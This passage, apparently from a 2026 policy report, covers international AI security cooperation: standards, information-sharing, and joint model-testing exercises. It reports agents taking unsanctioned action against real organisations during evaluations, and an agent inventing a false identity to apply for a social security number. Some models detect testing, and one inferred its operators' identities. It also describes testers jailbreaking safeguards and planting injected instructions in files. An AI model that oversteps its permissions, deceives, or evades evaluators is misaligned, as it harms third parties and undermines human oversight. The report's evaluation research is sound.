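The two governments can agree on a position, but to make it an ISO or ETSI standard they have to persuade a committee and win a vote, as Britain did with its code. A small group of allies also cannot make its own document an international standard just by calling it one. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges refused to treat a multi-country agreement on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels as an international standard, because new countries could join only by invitation. A test method that Britain and Canada agreed between themselves would probably fail for the same reason. ISO/IEC's membership is open to national bodies from around the world, so its approval would carry more weight in a trade dispute.

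Institutes that agree on how to evaluate models can also give the committees something to work from. ISO/IEC's rules allow a committee to adopt an outside organisation's document as a *Publicly Available Specification* when there is an urgent need. Adoption requires a simple majority in an eight-week vote. If the International Network published a method for cyber tests, SC 42 could in principle adopt it within months. The specification would last six years at most, after which the committee would have to convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

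Such a method could specify how many times to run a model, whether to switch off its safeguards, and how to report runs that fail for unrelated reasons. It could not safely include the test tasks, because a developer could train a model on them. The institutes would have to keep the tasks private and share them with each other under an agreement that protects confidential material.

### Are standards too slow for AI?

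The AI Act is the best evidence that standards are slow to produce. The Commission asked for standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, and a presentation published by the Council of the European Union projected delivery in the second half of that year. EN 18286 took 38 months from the original request. Meanwhile, the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

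These periods are long compared with how quickly the technology changes. If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, an ability that is new when a 36-month ISO/IEC project starts could be available in open-weight models for more than two years before the final vote.

In *What happened*, Smith attributes part of the European delay to particular causes: the complexity of the work, requirements that no existing international standard covered, and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. ETSI moved faster with a narrower subject and a nearly finished text.

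Committees can also shorten the procedure. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to drop the final vote on delayed AI standards that passed their public enquiry. Under this temporary measure, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A mistake reported during the enquiry may therefore remain in the published text until then.

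A better reply to the objection is that processes and test methods go out of date more slowly than test scores. In April 2026, only one model had finished the AI Security Institute's small simulated attack. By the end of the year, the same result would have been little help in identifying which leading model was most dangerous. But the advice to repeat a test many times, report the median and record any access that testers gave by mistake would have been as useful for Zero Energy in November as for the easier test in April.

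ETSI's standard mostly supports this reply. It doesn't contain the word "agent", but its rule that an AI system should get only the access it needs applies well to an agent with a company's passwords. It also requires developers to keep separate, tightly controlled environments for development, which is relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face. However, its duty to test covers models that a developer releases to operators or users, and the OpenAI agents did their damage during an evaluation. The standard mainly addresses attacks on AI systems, so even a standard made up of processes can miss a new kind of danger.

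Durable rules also tend to be vague. A developer whose model weights could be confidential must give them "proportionate protections". That will probably still be sensible advice in ten years, but it doesn't settle whether a given company's locks and passwords are good enough today, and somebody has to make that judgement again as attackers improve. ETSI has begun to address the problem of one-off checks with another specification, TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) describes as a method for automated, continuing assessment of systems that change through updates and retraining. This method can show sooner that a system no longer meets a requirement, but people still have to notice when the requirement itself is out of date. AI security institutes are well placed to notice because they see new models' abilities first, and they can warn each other before a standards committee has finished collecting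 comments.

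## Sharing information between governments

Before an institute warns a foreign partner, it has to know whether it may share the information, which depends mostly on where the information came from. An institute owns the scores from its own tests of public models. Developers usually attach conditions to scores from unreleased models, and a report about a foreign hacking group may come from another country's intelligence agency.

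| Kind of information | Example | Main limit on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | A report on how well models attack a simulated network | None, once it is public |
| Unpublished evaluation results | An unreleased model's score on the same network | The developer's terms |
| Vulnerabilities | A flaw in email software that has no fix yet | The danger of a leak before users can install a fix |
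| Threat intelligence | The servers that a hostile state is using for attacks | Secrecy rules, and the consent of whoever collected it |

The British institute's published research includes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. Testers who run the same program can compare methods without exchanging anything confidential.

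Unpublished results are harder to share, because rivals would like to know what a new model can do and attackers would like to know how to defeat its safeguards. *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's summary of its 2024 memorandum with the United States, allows for this by stating that the two institutes intend to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Because contracts are included, a promise to a company can take priority over cooperation with an ally.

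Anyone who finds a vulnerability normally has to tell the manufacturer first. Governments are also building national systems to handle the growing number of reports. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearing house with the private sector to deal with cyber vulnerabilities, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Allies that run the same software still need a way to get information from such a body.

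### Secrecy and the originator's consent

Governments classify information when its release could do serious damage. Britain has three levels, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and officials may see material at the upper two only if they have the right clearance and need it for their work. Before two countries exchange classified documents, they normally agree on how each will store the other's documents and which of their classification levels match. Australia's memorandum with Canada excludes classified material, so it doesn't need such an agreement.

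A test result can become more sensitive when combined with other facts. Officials may be able to use ordinary government email to report that a model can break into a certain make of pump controller, but they would need a more secure channel to send a list of the British waterworks that still use that controller.

Under the rule of *originator control*, whoever produced a piece of information decides who else may have it. If the United States gives Britain a report, Britain may not pass it to Norway without US permission. The rule slows sharing, but agencies share more because they keep control over who receives their information.

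The rule has limits, because a government can promise an ally that it will resist disclosure, but a court may still order it. In Britain, the foreign secretary tried to keep secret seven paragraphs of a court judgment about Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The paragraphs summarised what American intelligence had told Britain about his treatment. The foreign secretary argued that publishing them would break the rule and that Washington might share less in future. The Court of Appeal ordered publication in 2010, largely because an American court had already made findings about the same treatment public. Parliament later restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures.

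Cyber security teams use a simpler code, the Traffic Light Protocol, for unclassified warnings. Only the people who received a red message may know its contents. Recipients may share an amber message with colleagues, and with clients who need the information to protect themselves. They may share a green message with other security professionals but not publish it, and they may share a clear message with anyone. The code has no legal force, but it shows in one word how widely the originator wants the information shared, and AI institutes could use it just as easily.

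### A worked example

Suppose the UK AI Security Institute is testing an unreleased model from an American developer, with the safeguards off. The model finds an unknown flaw in software that controls pumps at waterworks in several countries, and writes a working exploit. The institute now knows that the model has a dangerous ability and that the pump software has a flaw, and different people need to know each of these facts.

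The developer hears about the model first, and nobody else has to consent. It can delay the release or train the model to refuse such work.

Within the British government, the institute shares its findings with its ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre. A sensible testing contract allows this from the start. The institute can also write directly to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did with their warning in November. It published that letter on its website the next day, but it could hardly publish details of an unrepaired flaw.

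The Centre tells the company that makes the pump software about the flaw. The Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which has a published procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. The default is to disclose. The company needs to know how the exploit works but not which model wrote it, so the Centre can leave the developer's secrets out of its message.

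Australia's institute would want to know about the model. If the Canberra memorandum resembles the Canadian one, it permits the British institute to share an unclassified result, but the developer's terms still apply. Unless the contract already covers Australia, the British institute has to ask the developer for permission. The developer might allow a limited message saying that a model due out next month can attack pump controllers without help, so waterworks should disconnect theirs from the internet. Australia could act on that without knowing the model's name or seeing the exploit.

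The Centre can warn its Five Eyes counterparts over secure systems. If an American agency replies that a hostile state is already trying to attack the same pumps, Britain has to ask the United States before telling Norway, which also has waterworks, because the intelligence is American. Agencies often prepare for such requests by writing a second, shorter version of a report that doesn't reveal how they got the information.

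The public should hear the details of a flaw last, once users have had time to install a fix. Results that expose no particular flaw can be published after a short wait. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out two weeks later.

Every request for consent takes time. If the developer and the American agency each need a week to reply, and Britain asks one after the other, Norway waits two weeks for the full warning. Britain could halve the delay by asking both at once, or nearly eliminate it by getting permission in advance, for example through a contract clause that lets the institute warn named allies of an immediate danger. Without such a clause, if the developer refused, the institute might have to choose between breaking its word to a company whose goodwill it needs and leaving an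 ally unwarned.

### How the Five Eyes cooperate

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. The two countries' signals intelligence bodies made a secret agreement in March 1946, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand had joined by the mid-1950s. The agreement, which became public in 2010, required each side to share what it got from foreign communications unless both had accepted an exception, and neither could deal with third parties on these matters until the other agreed.

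AI memorandums take almost the opposite approach. Under the Australia–Canada memorandum, the departments may choose what to share, and they need only try to give notice before passing on confidential material.

The cyber security agencies are the more public side of the partnership. Most of them are part of signals intelligence agencies, so their staff can read secret reports about an attacker and tell the public what to do without releasing the reports. In May 2023, for example, the five countries jointly described how a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had got into American critical infrastructure. They published the commands the group typed and the traces it left, so network staff anywhere could search their own records for them.

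### The statement of 22 June 2026

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page document from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, is written for company boards and executives rather than network staff. Six people signed it, none on behalf of an AI security institute: Stephanie Crowe for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand, Richard Horne for Britain, and Nick Andersen and David Imbordino for two American agencies.

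Its main claim is that frontier models will exceed what industry expects and transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." Near the end, the agencies make a more modest claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. Security staff who lived through the following autumn would probably accept the second claim. The first is harder to assess, because the agencies don't define the change they expect or give a date for it.

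They ask organisations to do five practical things:

- *Expose less.* Disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside, and isolate them.
- *Install fixes faster*, above all on operational systems, which often go a long time between updates.
- *Deal with old systems* that their makers no longer support.
- *Control who gets in*, with strong authentication and regular reviews of who has access to what.
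- *Prepare for a breach.* Test the response plan, assume that some attack will succeed, and concentrate on containing it quickly.

The agencies admit that none of this advice is new. They also want organisations to use AI themselves, for instance to find vulnerabilities earlier and watch for unusual behaviour. They want boards to make sure defences work during a real incident.

The statement cites no test result, incident or study to support its timing, and it names no model. The agencies may have relied on material they could not publish. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), released the following day by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this some support. It says the centre had access to frontier models and was working with their providers, and it tells organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents.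 But the agencies could also have cited public evidence, such as the British institute's April result for Claude Mythos Preview.

Later events fit the forecast fairly well. The rush of critical flaws known as Black October came within four months, and two models had solved Zero Energy within five. Still, the forecast is hard to prove wrong because it set no definite threshold. This matters little to a hospital, which ought to install fixes promptly on any timetable, but a finance ministry has to decide how much to spend this year and would have learned more from one published test score than from the whole statement.

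### Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States signed their memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, the two countries' AI safety institutes planned to share information across all their work, develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and consider staff exchanges. The arrangement has continued even though both countries have changed governments and renamed their institutes, which were still publishing joint work in 2026.

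In September 2025, the US and UK signed a much broader memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, during President Trump's state visit. Lentini and Adam's *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) describes a pact on AI, quantum and nuclear technology, and the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* also covers reactor fuel and fusion. In a deal this broad, a dispute over one subject can hold up the others. That December, according to press reports, the US paused the deal over trade disputes that had little to do with AI security.

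A more serious problem arose in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to be sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Washington then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a report in the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

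The official reason has some merit, because a model that can find flaws in American networks endangers them until someone repairs the flaws, and every extra tester adds a small risk of a leak. But British testers might find something that the American reviewers had missed. In effect, the White House claimed the same first say over companies' models that an intelligence agency has over its own reports. The 2024 memorandum did not help Britain, since it covers the institutes' joint work and does not bind the companies or the White House.

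The seventeen-day delay probably did little harm, because open-weight models take months to catch up. Its lasting effect is on the institute's planning. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access, and they suggest that it make itself useful in other ways, including as an honest broker that belongs to neither AI superpower.

Britain and the United States cooperate separately on military AI. On 22 September, two days before the first reports of the White House request, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) announced the start of work on a defence partnership on AI and autonomy. The partnership will link the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the US Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, partly to detect threats to sea lanes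 and air space. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) noted that the government had published no detailed timetable, budget or list of projects. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, made with Ukraine in August, provides for those two countries to develop military models together and set up "secure data and compute pathways" between them.

### Canada, Norway and Singapore

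Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was visiting London (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The partnership dates from May 2024 and links the two countries' institutes. According to the Cabinet Office, its priorities are now standards, information-sharing and technical cooperation.

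The second priority includes "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", which fills a gap that Australia and Canada left in their own memorandum. If Canadian intelligence learned that criminals were using a particular model to attack hospitals, it could tell Britain through an existing secure channel, and staff with security clearance at the British institute could design a test based on what the criminals were doing. The announcement doesn't explain the harder step of getting a report from an intelligence agency to an institute.

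On technical cooperation, the two governments promise to share information regularly about frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, although the partnership began more than two years earlier.

Norway belongs to NATO but not to the Five Eyes. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ministers signed on 12 November, commits them only to exploring cooperation, and names three pairs of bodies that might take part. The British institute and AI Norway might share knowledge of advanced AI's capabilities and risks, and good practice on security and testing. The two countries' cyber security authorities might join them on cyber security matters. A British defence taskforce and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI might look for military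 AI systems to develop and test together. The statement also covers computing infrastructure and research policy. Its full text is public, unlike that of the Canberra memorandum, and it expressly creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. It says that the ministers "agreed" to stay in contact, a word that British drafters usually avoid in non-binding documents, but the disclaimer leaves little doubt that the statement is not binding.

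The statement that Australia and Singapore signed on 24 November is the most political of these arrangements. Xinhua's *Australia, Singapore to deepen cooperation on AI, essential supplies* (2026) reports that both prime ministers signed it and that it commits them to cooperate on developing AI and shaping its international governance. Albanese said it would help keep the technology "under human control". CNA's *Singapore, Australia ink 2 pacts as PM Wong hails ‘trusted partnership’* (2026) lists only two agreements from the visit, on essential supplies and on carbon capture and storage, so the AI statement seems to be less formal than those.

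Officials from Australia and Singapore already had other ways to exchange information. The two countries first signed a memorandum on AI in March 2020, according to its successor, the Australian government's *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation on artificial intelligence between Australia and Singapore*. They also have a memorandum on cyber security. Building on both, senior officials held their first joint dialogue on cyber and digital policy on 30 July 2026, according to an Australian government announcement.

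| Arrangement | Form | Bodies linked | Type of information | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US, AI safety (April 2024) | Memorandum, public in summary | The two AI institutes | Evaluation methods, research and results, subject to contracts | Summary states intentions only |
| UK–US, defence AI (September 2026) | Announcement that work has begun | A British defence taskforce and a US defence AI office | Military AI and autonomy | No text published |
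| UK–Canada (October 2026) | Announced renewal of a 2024 partnership | The two AI institutes, with Five Eyes channels | Capabilities, risks, methods and sensitive reports | Announcement gives no legal terms |
| UK–Norway (November 2026) | Joint statement of intent, public in full | UK institute and AI Norway, the two cyber authorities, and two defence AI bodies | Potentially security practice, testing, capabilities and risks | Expressly not binding |
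| Australia–Singapore (November 2026) | Joint statement by prime ministers | The two governments | AI development and governance | Apparently political only |

### Too many separate deals?

Ten countries would need 45 agreements for every pair to have its own, but only one if they all joined the same arrangement. Each agreement brings contact points, meetings and plans, and much of the content repeats. For example, Britain's lists for Canada and Norway both include capabilities, risks, evaluation and good practice. The same few specialists have to serve every partner. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

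Bilateral deals also favour countries that are already close allies or have results to trade. Kenya helped to found the International Network and uses much of the same software as Britain, but a warning shared only through Five Eyes channels won't reach it. This is partly a matter of fairness, but it also affects the allies' own safety. In the example of linked networks, an undefended partner passes attacks on to others, so the allies have good reason to warn the weakest defenders too.

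The usual argument against a single wide arrangement is that governments share secrets only with governments they trust. Countries know that each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and one that expected its reports to circulate among ten governments would probably put less in them. Members might then share only information they wouldn't mind having leaked.

That is a good reason to keep exploits and intelligence reports within small groups, but not to restrict test methods or general findings, because an institute can remove dangerous details from those. Britain also doesn't have to choose between the International Network and its bilateral partnerships, since the UK government says its institute shares best practice through both.

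Alliances are an imperfect guide to trust. Britain's closest intelligence partner delayed British access to new models. The Queenslander's *Closer AI ties with Singapore despite Nvidia spy probe* (2026) reported that Australia went ahead with the Singapore statement despite an investigation into a Singaporean company linked to Nvidia and allegations of Chinese spying. These decisions are consistent if governments judge trust subject by subject. Sharing working exploits would call for much more caution than issuing a statement about governance, which contains little worth stealing.

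Institutes could reduce the duplication by preparing each warning in several versions from the start, much as intelligence agencies do. In the waterworks example, the Five Eyes agencies would get the intelligence about the attackers, and Norway would get a shorter report once the United States agreed. Kenya would need only a one-sentence warning to take its pump controllers off the internet, without the exploit, the model's name or any secret intelligence. If the developer had approved that sentence in advance, Britain could send it to every member of the International Network on the first day.

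## Testing AI models jointly

Any warning that a new model can attack pump controllers depends on a test, and a second institute that repeats the test may get a different result. This can happen even if neither institute made a mistake, because the score depends on the test setup as well as the model.

### Why competent teams get different results

Suppose a British and an Australian team both ask the same model to break into the same practice server. Their results can differ because of:

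- *Prompts*, the written instructions to the model. A team that spends a week refining them will usually get more out of the model than one that writes them in an hour.
- *Tools.* A model that can run programs can try out an attack and correct it, while one that can only write text has to get it right blind.
- *Attempts.* One team may run the model once and the other ten times.
- *Budget.* Models read and write in *tokens*, which are short words or parts of longer ones. A model that needs three million tokens to get in will fail if the testers stop it at two million.
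- *Scoring.* One team may count only a complete break-in, while the other gives partial credit for finding a password.

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a task in 20 percent of single attempts, it has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, because the probability of failing all ten is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 percent. Evaluators call the 89 percent figure *pass@10*. It is more useful than the single-attempt rate for assessing an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but less useful when one failure would expose the attacker.

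To convert another team's one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score, a team needs the other team's records for each task, because a published average isn't enough. A model that averages 20 percent over a hundred tasks may solve each of them one time in five, in which case ten attempts per task raise its score to about 89 percent. Or it may solve twenty tasks every time and the other eighty never, in which case its score stays at 20 percent.

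### How the International Network works

The International Network gives institutes a place to compare such records. Its members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they were the same in 2026. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement that led to the Network. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not become separate members.

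In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. It also describes the group's work more accurately, since its exercises have mostly been about measurement methods.

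The Network does not seem to have published a voting rule and appears to work by consensus. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute summarised what the members had agreed so far in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The paper lists eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before running it and report how uncertain the result is. It also lists five open questions, including how flexible a standard template for test reports should be, on which participants at the San Diego meeting could not agree.

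### The first exercise: the same model, three scores

Before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes spent October and November 2024 testing Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results. The teams chose public tests on which leading models already scored close to the maximum, because they wanted to study the process of testing together.

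| Institute | School maths problems, percent correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was more than six points lower. The teams exchanged code and read each other's transcripts. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted its final answer. Without another team's score for comparison, Singapore might have had no reason to suspect a fault.

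An F1 score falls when an answer omits part of the correct text or adds something extra. The gap between the three teams' F1 scores for reading comprehension was intentional. The American team told the model to reason first and spent more time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. All three scores are correct, but the American one is closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the British one to what an ordinary user might get.

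The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team supplied worked examples only in English, so the test itself may have caused some of the gap.

### The second exercise: ten languages

The next exercise examined whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nine members other than the United States tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including French and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and Singapore ran the main tests.

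One model gave acceptable answers 85 percent of the time on average and the other 74 percent. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in the best of the other languages.

The testers also wanted to know whether an AI model could grade the answers, since people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. Native speakers checked its grades and disagreed with 18.9 percent of the Japanese ones and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. The grader's most common mistake was accepting an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model being tested mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the sample would need, and the AI grader passed the answer even though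 the human failed it.

Some prompts did not test the same thing in every country. Canadian graders, who handled Cantonese, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a request to copy *The Waste Land* did not test whether a model would help somebody break the law there. Testers therefore have to adapt prompts to local law and custom as well as translate them. The scores are only indicative, because they come from a single run in each language and most languages had few graders.

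### The third exercise: AI agents

In July 2025 the same nine members published their largest exercise, on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyber-attacks.

#### Fraud and leaks

Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Their tools were simulated, so they sent no real money or email. In some tasks, the user asked for something criminal, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. A third group of tasks required care, such as a request to post several messages, one of which included a password.

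Model A passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and Model B 23 percent. Not all the failures involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't operate the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the innocent tasks failed for one of these reasons.

The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but completed only part of it, because they struggled with the translated tools. This made them look safer than they were, and the team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

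AI graders did worse in this exercise than in the second. One grader's judgments differed from people's on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23 to 41 percent. One of the graders identified that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

#### Cyber-attacks

The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. The tests used *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which an agent must find hidden text by exploiting a weakness. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks of this kind, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. The United States took no part, but its institute had built the version of Cybench that the others used.

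The teams gave two open models, E and F, ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running system commands and Python programs. With the standard prompt in one comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5 percent on Cybench. Model F managed 56.5 and 8.2 percent. The choice of tasks mattered more than any setting the teams changed afterwards:

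| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Doubling the token limit | Almost no extra successes |
| Running ten attempts instead of five | Little further gain in precision |
| Asking for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect |
| Removing one tool | No significant effect on success, but far more tokens used |
| Raising the temperature | Lower scores for one model |

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, the variety of Model E's actions on Intercode more than doubled, but the model's average score fell by 39 percent. The report's detailed results identify Model E as the model sensitive to temperature, but its closing list of findings names Model F, apparently by mistake.

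Without the Python tool, the agents easily switched to starting Python from the command line, but this wasted tokens. On Intercode, token use rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A team with a tight budget might have stopped the agents before they finished and reported a lower score.

Model E hit the token limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts on Cybench. Doubling the limit hardly helped, because in more than half of its attempts the model repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F tended to give up early instead.

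This result is no longer reliable as general advice. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises research from 2026 in which raising the limits on computing changed agents' measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. Seah and colleagues had warned that stronger models might be able to use a larger budget. An institute therefore has to recheck the limit for each generation of models.

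The most useful discovery was that some of the tasks were faulty. One Intercode task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a download that the test computer couldn't reach, and both models failed it all ten times. A keyword search found signs of similar problems in 40 percent of Model F's failures and 13 percent of Model E's. Those figures are rough, and a better model might have found a way round many of the faults. Still, three institutes using the same faulty tasks could have agreed closely on a score that was too low. People found the faults by reading transcripts, and comparing scores would not have revealed them.

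### The British and American tests of 2024

The Network practised mostly on open-weight models, but the British and American institutes jointly tested two models from American companies before their release. These were the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. In each case, the institutes gave the developer their findings before publishing a summary.

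"Joint" meant less than it suggests, since each institute ran its own tests. The Americans used 40 public cyber challenges. The British used 47, of which they had developed 32 privately, and reported the share solved at "apprentice" level. The table combines the results from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

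| Model | American tests | Best comparison model | British tests | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

The institutes' rankings differed both times. In the American tests o1 beat every comparison model, but in the British ones it scored ten points below the best. The institutes used small, different sets of challenges, and both had to adapt their software to help o1 recover from errors because it had trouble using tools. A government that saw only one set of results would have been misled about how o1 compared with its rivals.

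In the British figures, the highest score among the comparison models rose from 29 percent in November to 46 percent in December, on a set of 47 challenges that the institutes described in the same words both times. The only model added to the comparison group was the upgraded Sonnet, which had scored 36 percent in November, so at least one model's score must have risen by ten points or more in a month. The changes to the testing software may explain the increase.

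Both institutes also got past Sonnet's safeguards with public jailbreaks, and the British institute used private ones too. They cautioned that these results alone could not determine how risky the model was, since developers have other protections.

### What came next

The UK institute's list of publications shows no later joint test of an unreleased American model. By 2026 the institute was publishing its own evaluations of models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and each government had its own agreements with developers. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the American agreements included earlier partnerships that officials had renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities.

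The British and American institutes publicly resumed joint testing with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. NIST announced that the institutes had assessed its cyber skills between those dates. This gave defenders some warning before anyone could download the model.

The institutes gave Kimi K3 initial access to a deliberately vulnerable, undefended simulated network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 produced no full exploits, while leading American models produced 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

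One success in ten attempts shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. If the true rate is 10 percent, another team running the same ten attempts has a 35 percent chance of seeing no successes, and might then report in good faith that the model could not complete the attack.

In July 2026, members of the Network met in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first document on best practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Much of its advice addresses problems from the exercises. It says testers comparing models should always score answers the same way, but may use different prompts for each model to see its best performance. They should also keep full transcripts and record the exact model version, settings and provider, because the same model can have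 materially different abilities when served by different providers.

The guidance also explains how to improve prompts without accidentally inflating the score. With 100 questions, a team might try out its wording on 70 to 80 of them and report only the score on the rest, which it has not looked at. Otherwise the prompt may suit the questions it was tuned on and work less well on others.

The document covers only existing, automatically graded tests. It leaves out agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, which are the subjects that matter most for AI security. For agents, it refers readers to guidance from NIST, METR and others. The members finished it the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a year after publishing their own exercise on agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next round will pay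 particular attention to agents.

### What joint testing is worth

The best argument for joint testing is that it catches errors. Singapore corrected its maths score within weeks because two other teams had run the same test. The o1 results suggest that governments also gain when institutes use different tests, provided they publish both sets of scores and explain why they differ.

Joint testing gives smaller institutes experience they would struggle to get alone. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the accompanying tools for the 2025 exercise. Australia ran cyber tests in that exercise four months before its government announced an institute. Newcomers can also learn from what larger institutes publish about their accidents. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later published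 the changes it had made to its test environment.

However, no member has to delay a model or restrict its use because of a joint test, and following the guidance is voluntary. The second exercise didn't reveal which score belonged to which model, and the third didn't name its models at all, so the results would have been little help to a hospital choosing a model. This was a reasonable concession to get nine governments to work on methods together, but it means that the exercises have improved the testers' skills rather than the safety of the models. The British and American tests came closer to affecting a product, because the developers received the findings before release and could choose to act on them.

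A deeper problem is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In the 2025 exercise, an agent invented a false identity, used it to apply for a social security number, and then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In an experiment that UK AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside a closed test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history, even though the institute had taken precautions against this.

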